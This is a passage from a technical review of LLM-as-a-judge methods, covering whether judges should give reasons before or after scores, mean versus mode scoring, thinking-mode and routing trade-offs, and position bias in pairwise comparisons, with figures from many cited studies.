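Reason-first prompts may also make the judge follow the rubric more closely, which helps only if the rubric is right. G-Eval's released prompt for fluency used a scale of 1 to 3 instead of SummEval's 1 to 5, and its criteria differed from those given to the human raters. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the reason-first judge's correlation with human ratings, probably because the model tends to follow the written criteria when it writes its analysis before the score. This fits the dialogue experiment, where the order seemed to matter more when the prompt contained special rules.

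### How a later explanation can affect an earlier score

The average correlation on SummEval was 0.50 when the judge was asked to give a score and then explain it, and 0.35 when it was asked for the score alone. This is puzzling at first, because output cut off right after the number would look just like a score-only judge's.

An explanation written after the score can't affect it, but the request for one is part of the prompt, so it changes x in the formula above and can change P(s | x). Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to justify its score tends to give one that is easy to justify, and that such scores are closer to human scores. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since the human writing that models are trained on contains many ratings followed by explanations, and in careful reviews the explanation usually fits the rating.

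Part of the gain may simply come from dropping the words "scores ONLY", which may have made the judge worse, perhaps by encouraging a hasty answer. ChatGPT mostly answered the open question with a bare number, just as it did under the score-only prompt, yet the average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.43, more than half of the gain from asking for an explanation after the score. The open question also restated the criterion right before the verdict (for coherence, the question was how well the sentences fit together), which may have helped too.

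The dialogue experiment shows the same kind of effect, but it had no human ratings with which to check whether the effect was an improvement. The average score changed by between 0.13 and 0.98 points when the prompt asked for reasons after the score rather than for the score alone. With the November version of GPT-4, adding this request made more difference than changing the order of the fields.

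A user who needs only the score can therefore ask for the explanation after it and stop the model before it writes one. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) took a similar approach. Its judge, OLMo2-32B, had to score hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2, using a prompt adapted from one that asked for the explanation first. Putting the score first increased agreement with human annotations, and each judgment used 10 tokens instead of about 150.

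### Evaluation steps as ready-made reasoning

G-Eval also puts reasoning before the score, by having the model generate evaluation steps. The model writes these steps before it sees any candidate, so they can include an instruction to check the order of events, but not the finding that a particular summary gets that order wrong.

Chiang and Lee tested the steps by adding them to a score-only prompt. On SummEval, the steps raised r from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance, but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four changes were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311 and did not significantly change it for the other three criteria.

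Asking for an explanation helped more than adding the steps. For coherence, a score-first prompt without the steps reached a correlation of 0.557, compared with 0.450 for a score-only prompt with them. On Topical-Chat, adding the steps to a score-first prompt raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.05 on three criteria and lowered it by about as much on groundedness.

### What later experiments found

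Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't support a general rule that judges should give their reasons before the score. In *HPSS*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that asked for no explanation, an explanation before the score, or an explanation after it. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, scored summaries, dialogue replies, stories and short descriptions of hotels and restaurants. The table gives the estimated effect of each choice on the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings, apparently in hundredths, with standard deviations in brackets.

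| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.54 (2.00) | +0.32 (1.48) |
| Before the score | −0.56 (2.03) | −0.02 (1.74) |
| After the score | +0.02 (1.65) | −0.30 (1.28) |

The best and worst choices differ by about 0.01 in correlation, far less than the variation between tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, changing the scoring scale from 1–3 to 1–100 made more than five times as much difference. These estimates come from an automatic search that also changed other parts of the prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of the order. But Wen and colleagues also ran a separate test on Topical-Chat, changing one part at a time, and again found that explanations made a negligible difference for GPT-4o-mini. They note that this conflicts with Chiang and Lee's result.

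*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest replication of the field-order experiment. Two judges, the small model Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, stated whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion on a list. Depending on the prompt, the explanation came before the verdict, came after it or was left empty.

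Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings. They were also more lenient than reason-first judges, recognising more of the criteria that an answer met but wrongly accepting more of those it didn't. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models, so the result doesn't show which order produces verdicts closer to human judgments.

Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train two small models, and had a stronger model grade the trained models' answers on four test sets. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the trained models scored higher in all eight comparisons when the verdict came before the reasons, by an average of 0.018 on a scale where 1 is full marks. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, putting the verdict first led to higher scores in four comparisons, lower scores in two and equal scores in two, and the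 average difference was close to zero. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then base its verdict on it. If so, the usual argument for asking for reasons first applies only to judges that can explain their verdicts well enough.

Some other studies compare giving reasons before the verdict with giving no reasons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict straight away. On the harder comparisons, the weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. Consistency here means that a judge's verdicts agree with one another, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Order Matters* (2026) reports that two judges of image sequences improved moderately when they analysed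 the sequences before judging them, but evaluation was slower.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured how well twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people when judging answers. The models compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with and without giving reasons before each verdict. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie), so a judge can't do well just by choosing the most common one.

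When the judge assessed all five criteria in one call, asking for reasons raised the average by 1.4 points out of 100. Most of this gain came from three small models that often failed to give a readable verdict. Asking for reasons made more of their verdicts readable, and they gained 7.0 points on average. Six of the other nine judges got worse. When each criterion was assessed in a separate call, asking for reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points, and the largest drop, 4.6 points, was for truthfulness.

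The study also shows why reasons may not correct a bad verdict. Human readers saw the judge's reasons without the question or the answers, and tried to tell which answer the judge preferred. When the verdict was wrong, they could identify it from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict. Because the reasons usually supported the wrong verdict, a user who checks only whether the two match will miss most of these errors.

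Checking whether the reasons support the verdict is even less useful when the reasons come second. Zhang and colleagues found that, in seven of eight settings, explanations supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote them afterwards. The judge's input then already includes the verdict, so a good match may show only that the model can produce reasons for a verdict it has already given.

For judges without a thinking mode, the evidence favours neither order in general. The safest way to choose is to test both orders on a sample of texts that people have rated, and keep the same order for the whole project. If both do equally well, putting the score first saves compute, because the software can stop the model after the score.

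### Judges that reason before answering

The argument for reasons first is weaker for models with a thinking mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before their visible answer. If t is that reasoning, a score-first answer has the probability:

P(t | x) × P(s | x, t) × P(r | x, t, s)

The judge writes the score before the visible reasons but after t, so it can work through the candidate before choosing a number. In Summary B, it could identify the confusion about who fell in t and then write a low score in the first field. The order of the visible fields should therefore matter less. It might still matter somewhat, because a reason-first judge writes a second, shorter account before giving its score, and that account could leave out something that was in t.

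No published study appears to have swapped the order of reasons and score with thinking mode on and compared the results with human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, but not the order of the output. Mikhailov and colleagues included models that can reason before answering, but never asked for the score first.

The near-zero effect that Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-20B may be due to its being a reasoning model. It is also far more capable than Qwen2.5-3B, the judge they compared it with, and that alone could explain the difference. A proper test would run the same judge with thinking mode on and off, using both field orders in each mode, on texts that people have already scored.

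## Reading the score and deciding how much reasoning to allow

When a judge gives its score without writing reasons first, the score comes from a single set of probabilities. At temperature 0 the software keeps the most probable score, the mode score, and throws the other probabilities away. The mean score uses them all:

mean score = Σ s × P(s | x)

The sum runs over every score s on the scale, and x is the prompt, as before. Suppose one answer gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while another gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. Both have a mode score of 4, so they tie. Their mean scores are 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4 and 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6, so the first answer wins.

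Computing the mean requires the probabilities of the score tokens, which not every provider makes available. Without them, the mean can be estimated by running the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 and averaging the scores. In twenty runs, the first answer would get about twelve 4s and eight 5s, but the judge would have to produce twenty scores instead of one.

### How much the mean score helps

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two ways of reading a score on RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models, including the specialist evaluator Prometheus-2-7B. Each judge worked in three formats: scoring one answer at a time from 1 to 9, scoring two answers in one prompt, and naming the better of two answers. A correct preference counted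 as one point and a tie as half a point.

The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Each case combines a judge, a format, a prompt with or without written reasons, and one of five sets of pairs (MT-Bench and the four RewardBench categories). The same judges and answers recur across cases, so the cases are not independent. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored one answer at a time.

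| Judge | Mode, brief reasons first | Mode, score only | Mean, brief reasons first | Mean, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Ties account for nearly all of the mean's accuracy advantage over the mode. With the score-only prompt, GPT-4o's mode scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs. On those pairs the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. That adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and the same calculation gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Where the mode scores differed, the mean was about as accurate as the mode.

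A finer scale doesn't reduce ties by itself. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's mode scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the nine-point scale, probably because the judge gave the same few numbers repeatedly. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number on the 99-point scale cut ties to 3% and reached 86.5% accuracy, against 81.7% for the mode, so it suits a user who needs whole-number scores.

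Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low score. The penalty is the lower semi-deviation, a standard deviation that counts only the scores below the mean:

σ₋ = √( Σ P(s | x) × max(mean − s, 0)² )

If the judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, the cautious mean is also 4. If it gives equal probability to a 3 and a 5, the ordinary mean is still 4, but the cautious mean subtracts a penalty of √(0.5 × 1²) = 0.71, which lowers the score to 3.29. Using the cautious mean raised score-only accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

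### Why brief reasons can make scores worse

With mean scoring, prompts without written reasons did better than those with reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two formats that asked for scores. When the judge scored responses one at a time on RewardBench, dropping the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of spread in the probabilities the judge gives to different scores. Suppose a judge explaining its score for Summary B, in which the tourist seems to fall, is equally likely to mention the confusion and give a 2 or to leave it out and give a 4. A score-only judge might give the two scores equal probability, for a mean of 3. A reason-first judge writes one explanation and then puts nearly all the probability on the matching score, so its mean is close to 2 or close to 4.

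The total variance of a reason-first judge's scores has two parts, where r is the explanation:

Var(s) = average over r of Var(s | r) + variance over r of mean(s | r)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written an explanation. The second is the disagreement among the explanations it could have written. Reading the probabilities after a single explanation captures only the first part, but in the example almost all of the uncertainty is in the second.

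The measured distributions did narrow. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.82 points without reasons to 0.31 with them, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. But the narrowing can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's scores narrowed more than Llama's, yet its accuracy hardly changed while Llama's fell by 6.6 points. GPT-4o probably wrote better reasons, which made up for the lost spread.

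Having the model write several explanations and averaging the scores would recover the second part of the variance but would take more calls. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also used only one reasoning prompt per format, which asked for a brief explanation, so their result applies only to short explanations.

### When the judge names the better answer

Reasons usually helped when the judge picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. With the mean, which here averages the probabilities of the two possible choices, brief reasons raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.1% to 63.9% for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o was the exception, falling from 90.5% to 88.6%, but it also did slightly better with reasons on MT-Bench.

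Prometheus-2-7B depended most on giving reasons. Its accuracy on MT-Bench was 75.4% with them and 33.4% without, which is worse than guessing. It was trained to write feedback before a verdict, so an immediate choice was probably too unlike its training. When it scored both answers in one prompt without reasons, it reached 80.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two scores act as an intermediate step, so the judge doesn't have to make the whole comparison at once.

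Listwise judging gave a different result, although it was tested only with GPT-4o. The model ranked several answers either directly or after comparing every pair in writing. Direct ranking was more accurate on all three test sets, by 3 to 8 points when the software read only the text of the ranking. The written comparisons may have narrowed the judge's options the way an explanation does.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in pairwise judging. They also asked untrained judges to name the better answer on RewardBench, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 68.8% to 58.8% and barely changed that of Qwen2.5-7B (77.5% against 77.4%). In the earlier experiment, the most probable choice of Llama-3.1-8B, a later release of Llama-3-8B, was right 58.9% of the time without reasons and 68.9% with them. Differences in the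 prompt wording, the model version or the handling of the answer order can evidently outweigh whatever general effect short reasons have.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also reported mixed results. Without an explanation, seven of the thirteen judges became less consistent on hard pairs and six became more consistent. Weaker judges seemed to need the explanation more than strong ones did, but the figures fit this pattern only loosely. Removing the explanation raised the share of hard pairs on which Qwen3-30B gave conflicting verdicts when the two answers swapped places from 41% to 65%. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, improved from 50% to 42%, while GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, also reason before they write anything visible, so the shorter prompt removed their explanation but not their reasoning.

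### Thinking mode and the cheaper alternatives

A model with a thinking mode can produce far longer reasoning than the brief explanations in these tests. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched the mode on and off in three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judges were asked to pick the better answer in each RewardBench pair and saw each pair in both orders. With thinking off, the researchers also tried adding worked examples, a rubric or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining three runs into one verdict.

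The table gives the results for the largest model. Accuracy is in percent, the gain is the average over the four categories, and compute is relative to the plain prompt with thinking off.

| Addition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Gain | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Three runs | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
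| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Thinking mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Thinking mode helped the most, at less than twice the compute. Jayarao and colleagues contrast it with seven examples, which helped less than half as much at about eight times the compute. But examples were the weakest alternative in the table. A rubric helped slightly more than seven examples and used a fraction of the compute. A reference answer gave well over half the benefit of thinking mode, although its compute figure excludes the compute a stronger model needs to write it.

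The judge has to read seven extra questions, with two answers each, before the new pair. If these examples stay the same from one judgment to the next, software can also avoid some of the added computation by storing the model's computations for them and reusing them. The estimate doesn't account for this reuse.

The compute figure may understate the practical difference between the two modes because it includes reading the question and the two answers. That reading takes the same compute in both modes and makes up about four-fifths of the total when thinking is off. For the text the judge writes, thinking mode used 3.6 to 7.3 times as much compute, depending on the category. This ratio is more relevant than the total for users who pay extra for output tokens or have to wait for the verdict.

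A rubric clearly beat thinking mode only in the safety category, by 95.3% to 87.7%. The gap was wider with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 84.5% to 71.7%. Jayarao and colleagues argue that judging safety means applying a policy, so writing the policy out helps the judge more than thinking at length does.

However, each subset of RewardBench had its own rubric. The one for dangerous requests stated that the correct behaviour was to refuse, and another covered harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The judge therefore did not have to work out whether a request deserved a refusal, which is often the hardest part of the decision. A general safety rubric would leave that to the judge, so it would probably help less.

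Thinking mode raised the average by about 10 points at every size, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model remained a poor judge, scoring below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on. It failed to give a readable verdict on 7% of Chat Hard items and 4% of Safety items. If those count as errors, it was right on almost exactly half of the rest, which is no better than guessing. The safety rubric lowered this model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%.

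The gains carried over to other languages. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, thinking mode raised the largest model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%. As in English, most of the improvement was on reasoning and difficult chat, with none on ordinary chat.

### Which tasks repay longer reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen 3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. In safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the judge less accurate.

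One of their mathematics examples requires counting the factors of 7 in 50!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so there are eight. One candidate missed the extra factor. The judge preferred that candidate for its detailed explanations when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on it counted the factors itself and chose the correct answer.

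Reasoning misled the judge, however, on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge picked the right candidate with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it chose the wrong multiple-choice option and then marked the correct candidate down for disagreeing. A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, but longer reasoning doesn't supply a fact it never learned.

The 4-billion-parameter model in the Qwen study by Jayarao and colleagues shows a similar division. In RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, the model got 16.6% of the items right only in thinking mode and 1.7% right only with the plain prompt. For ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking mode introduced about two-thirds as many errors as it removed.

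Training can also change how much reasoning helps. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned their judges on 707 difficult comparisons with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the closing summary of each piece of reasoning because they thought one decisive point is usually enough for a verdict. They then used reinforcement learning and a related method to favour reasoning that led to the correct choice. Llama-3-8B, which had fallen to 58.8% when simply told to reason, reached 84.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 77.5% to 85.3%.

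Much of that gain came from learning to judge rather than from reasoning itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.5% after training on the same preferences without any written reasoning, but only 79.8% when it learned by copying correct examples of reasoning. It did better with reasoning than without it only when training rewarded the verdict, and then by less than two points. Huang and colleagues also found that longer reasoning was not always more accurate.

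Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge of solutions. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on judging answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time. Fine-tuning for reasoning did not improve their judgments of other models' reasoning, and it made them worse at noticing when one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. Extra computation during judging helped OpenAI's o4-mini most clearly and the other models inconsistently.

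### Why the experiments disagree

The main results seem to conflict. The table lists how much accuracy changed when a judge wrote more before its verdict. All the figures come from RewardBench except the last, which covers several test sets.

| Study | Judge | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | Brief reasons | Pointwise, mean | −6.6 |
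| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Choice only | Brief reasons | Pairwise, mode | +10.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Choice only | Written reasoning | Pairwise | −10.0 |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Thinking off | Thinking on | Pairwise | +10.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Short explanation | Thinking on | Pairwise | +4.5 |

The type of task explains where thinking mode helps, but not why brief reasons hurt. Brief reasons did the most harm on mathematics and code, where longer reasoning helps. In pointwise scoring, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the reasoning category from 81.9% to 70.2%, while thinking mode raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same category from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that writes only a few sentences may settle on an opinion before it has checked the proof or program.

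Model size doesn't reliably predict how much reasoning helps, either. In one study, thinking mode added about 10 points for all three model sizes. In the other, it added 8.3 points for the smallest model, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. None of the models in these two studies had more than 8 billion parameters, so gains of this size may not carry over to the most capable judges now in use. A stronger judge makes fewer errors for reasoning to correct, which limits the gain, and GPT-4o's results changed by only a point or two in either direction.

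The judging format is a better explanation. Changing it reversed the effect of brief reasons within a single study, with the same small judges and test items. But the result for Llama-3-8B contradicts this explanation, so it describes a tendency at most.

The studies also differ in what they count as no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues told the judge in non-reasoning mode to begin with a short explanation. The compute estimates of Jayarao and colleagues imply that their judge also explained its verdicts with thinking off, since it wrote between a fifth and a third as much text as it read, far more than a bare verdict requires. Both baselines therefore resemble the brief-reasons condition of Wang and colleagues rather than the score-only one. Long reasoning can still be better than short reasons for choosing between two answers, even though short reasons can be worse than none for scoring.

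No one has yet compared one model's score-only mean with its verdict after long thinking on the same answers, so the evidence supports a fairly narrow rule. A judge that scores general quality without a thinking mode should usually give the score alone, and the software should take the mean. A judge of mathematics or code should think at length if it can. For pairwise choices, the effect of asking for brief reasons varies so much between models and prompts that it has to be tested on labelled pairs.

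### Routing between the two modes

Long reasoning helps on some items and wastes tokens on others, so a router can decide for each item whether to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues built one called RACER. They ran each judge on about 40,000 labelled pairs, both with and without reasoning, and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it took. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from numerical representations of the question and the two answers, when to turn reasoning on.

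Training aims for the highest accuracy whose average cost stays within a budget C, where a cost of 1 is that of the non-reasoning mode. The software maximises

accuracy − λ × (cost − C)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the router overspends, λ rises and reasoning becomes less attractive. When there is money to spare, λ falls towards zero.

A router that keeps to its budget on the training data may still overspend if users later send harder questions. RACER therefore trains for a range of possible shifts in the data by giving extra weight to examples with wrong verdicts or high costs. If rᵢ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average, the weight in the accuracy term is proportional to exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ). With τ = 1, each wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a correct one, and a smaller τ increases this ratio. The cost term uses a similar weight to emphasise the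 most expensive items.

In one test, the researchers trained the router on items that needed little computation and then gave it items that needed more. Only the version with the cost weights stayed within the compute budget, though it was less accurate. The main experiments used the accuracy weights alone.

The clearest published figures are for Llama-3.1-8B as the non-reasoning judge and a version of it that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning judge. The random router in the table turned reasoning on about as often as RACER did, but regardless of the item.

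| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Random, budget 2 | 73.0% | 2.4 |
| RACER, budget 2 | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| RACER, budget 3 | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.1 |

With a budget of 2, RACER scored within a point of reasoning on every item, using half the compute. With a budget of 3 it did slightly better than reasoning on every item, because it can skip reasoning where that would lead the judge to a wrong verdict. The compute figures exclude the model that turns each text into numbers. In the main experiments that model had 4 billion parameters, more than the smallest judge, so routing may save little compute with that judge.

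Asking the judge whether it needs to reason did not work. The Qwen 3 models answered yes on at least 99.5% of items, so accuracy and compute use were practically the same as with constant reasoning. The prompt may partly explain this, because it offered careful step-by-step thinking without mentioning the extra compute required.

A user without 40,000 labelled pairs can route by type of task instead. In the Qwen3-4B results, using thinking mode only for the Reasoning and Chat Hard categories would have given an average accuracy of 88.5% at 1.6 times the compute of the plain prompt, compared with 89.7% at 1.8 times for using it on everything. A user can easily recognise mathematics and code in advance but not difficult chat, and without thinking mode for difficult chat the average would drop to 83.9%.

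## How the order of the candidates changes the verdict

A pairwise judge reads one candidate before the other, and the order alone can decide the verdict. Suppose a judge compares Summary B, in which the tourist seems to fall, with Summary C, which repeats a word. If it sees the pair in both orders and picks whichever summary comes first each time, its verdicts give no reason to prefer either one.

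### Flip rate and tilt

Researchers measure position bias by running every pair of candidates twice, once in each order. When the judge must name a winner, consistency is the share of pairs on which it picks the same candidate both times, and the flip rate is the share on which it picks a different candidate. The flip rate is the sum of first-slot preference, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and second-slot preference, the share on which it picks the second slot both times.

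Another common measure, the tilt, pools all the verdicts instead of comparing them pair by pair. If P(A) is the share of verdicts that go to the first slot, the tilt is |P(A) − 0.5|. It is 0 when both slots win equally often and 0.5 when one slot always wins.

The flip rate and the tilt can differ widely. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. On 60 pairs it picks the same text both times, on 20 it picks the first slot both times, and on 20 it picks the second slot both times. The flip rate is 40%. The first slot gets one verdict from each of the 60 stable pairs and two from each of the 20 pairs where it wins both times, for a total of 100 out of 200. P(A) is therefore 0.5, and the tilt is zero.

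If f is the first-slot preference and s is the second-slot preference, then:

flip rate = f + s

tilt = |f − s| / 2

The tilt can never be more than half the flip rate, and it can be zero at any flip rate. (Both formulas assume that the judge can't declare a tie.)

The tilt measures how much a candidate would gain on average from always appearing in the better slot. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that depend on the order. It matters more when each verdict has its own consequence, such as deciding which answer a user sees.

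Some flips are due to chance, because a judge may change its verdict even when it gets the same prompt twice. So it helps to compare the flip rate with the share of verdicts that change between identical runs.

### The 2023 demonstrations

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight chatbot, with each of two other chatbots on their answers to 80 questions. Each judge scored both answers in one prompt, which included an instruction not to let their order affect its judgment. The last column of the table includes changes to or from a tie.

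| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 66 when it came second. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer. When it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot, swapping the order changed four verdicts, but the changes cancelled out and Vicuna won equally often in both positions.

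Zheng and colleagues made the task harder by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so that the judge had to compare two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. When the verdict changed with the order, all three models mostly favoured the first answer. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of the pairs and never favoured the second.

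ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the two studies tested closely related models, but one favoured the second answer and the other favoured the first. The studies used different prompts and answers, and either difference could have reversed the preference. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-3.5's preference switched from the first answer to the second.

Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on humanities questions and 42% on writing to 86% on both mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues warn that judges are often confidently wrong about mathematics and code, so a consistent verdict may still be a mistake. Consistency also depended on which chatbots were being compared. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

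### Fifteen judges and the gap in quality

For *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 100,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each judge compared answers from many models with those of a fixed opponent, which was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. The judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench.

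To check whether the flips were due to chance, the researchers ran each prompt in a sample three times at temperature 1 and computed the average share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Capable judges generally scored above 0.85, but a judge that guessed between two options would average 0.75. GPT-4's score of 0.97 on MT-Bench is stronger evidence against chance. It implies that two runs of the same prompt disagreed about 6% of the time, whereas swapping the answers changed the verdict on 18% of pairs.

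Shi and colleagues measure the direction of the bias with a score called preference fairness, which runs from −1 if the judge always picks the first slot to 1 if it always picks the second. Their formula weights the flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips. In the notation used above, it simplifies to a plain difference:

s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s) = s − f

They then rescale the result for each judge and task. Before rescaling, its size is exactly twice the tilt. The table gives flip rates and preference fairness for five of the judges. On DevBench, a change between a tie and a preference counts as a flip.

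| Judge | MT-Bench flips | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench flips | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | −0.05 | 11% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 0.02 | 17% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 0.01 | 24% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.12 | 20% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 0.18 | 77% | 0.75 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resemble the judge in the worked example. Swapping the candidates changed their verdicts on nearly a fifth of pairs, but about as many of those pairs favoured the first slot as the second. On DevBench, GPT-4 leaned towards the first slot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards the second, so a lean found on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

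Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the candidates differed more in quality. They estimated the quality gap as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, counting every flipped pair as half a win. Consistency was lowest when the win rate was close to 50% and rose towards both extremes.

Part of this relationship follows from how the gap is calculated. If a model wins a share w of its pairs in both orders and loses a share l in both, its win rate is 0.5 + (w − l)/2 and the estimated gap is |w − l|/2. The gap therefore can't exceed half the judge's consistency, w + l. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every model a win rate of exactly 50%, even if one model was far better than the rest.

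The finding still looks right, because other evidence doesn't have this problem. In the 2023 studies, GPT-4 flipped much less when one of the two chatbots was clearly weaker. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are hard to spot. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench. How often a judge flips probably depends on how clear the difference is to that judge.

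### Moving the article

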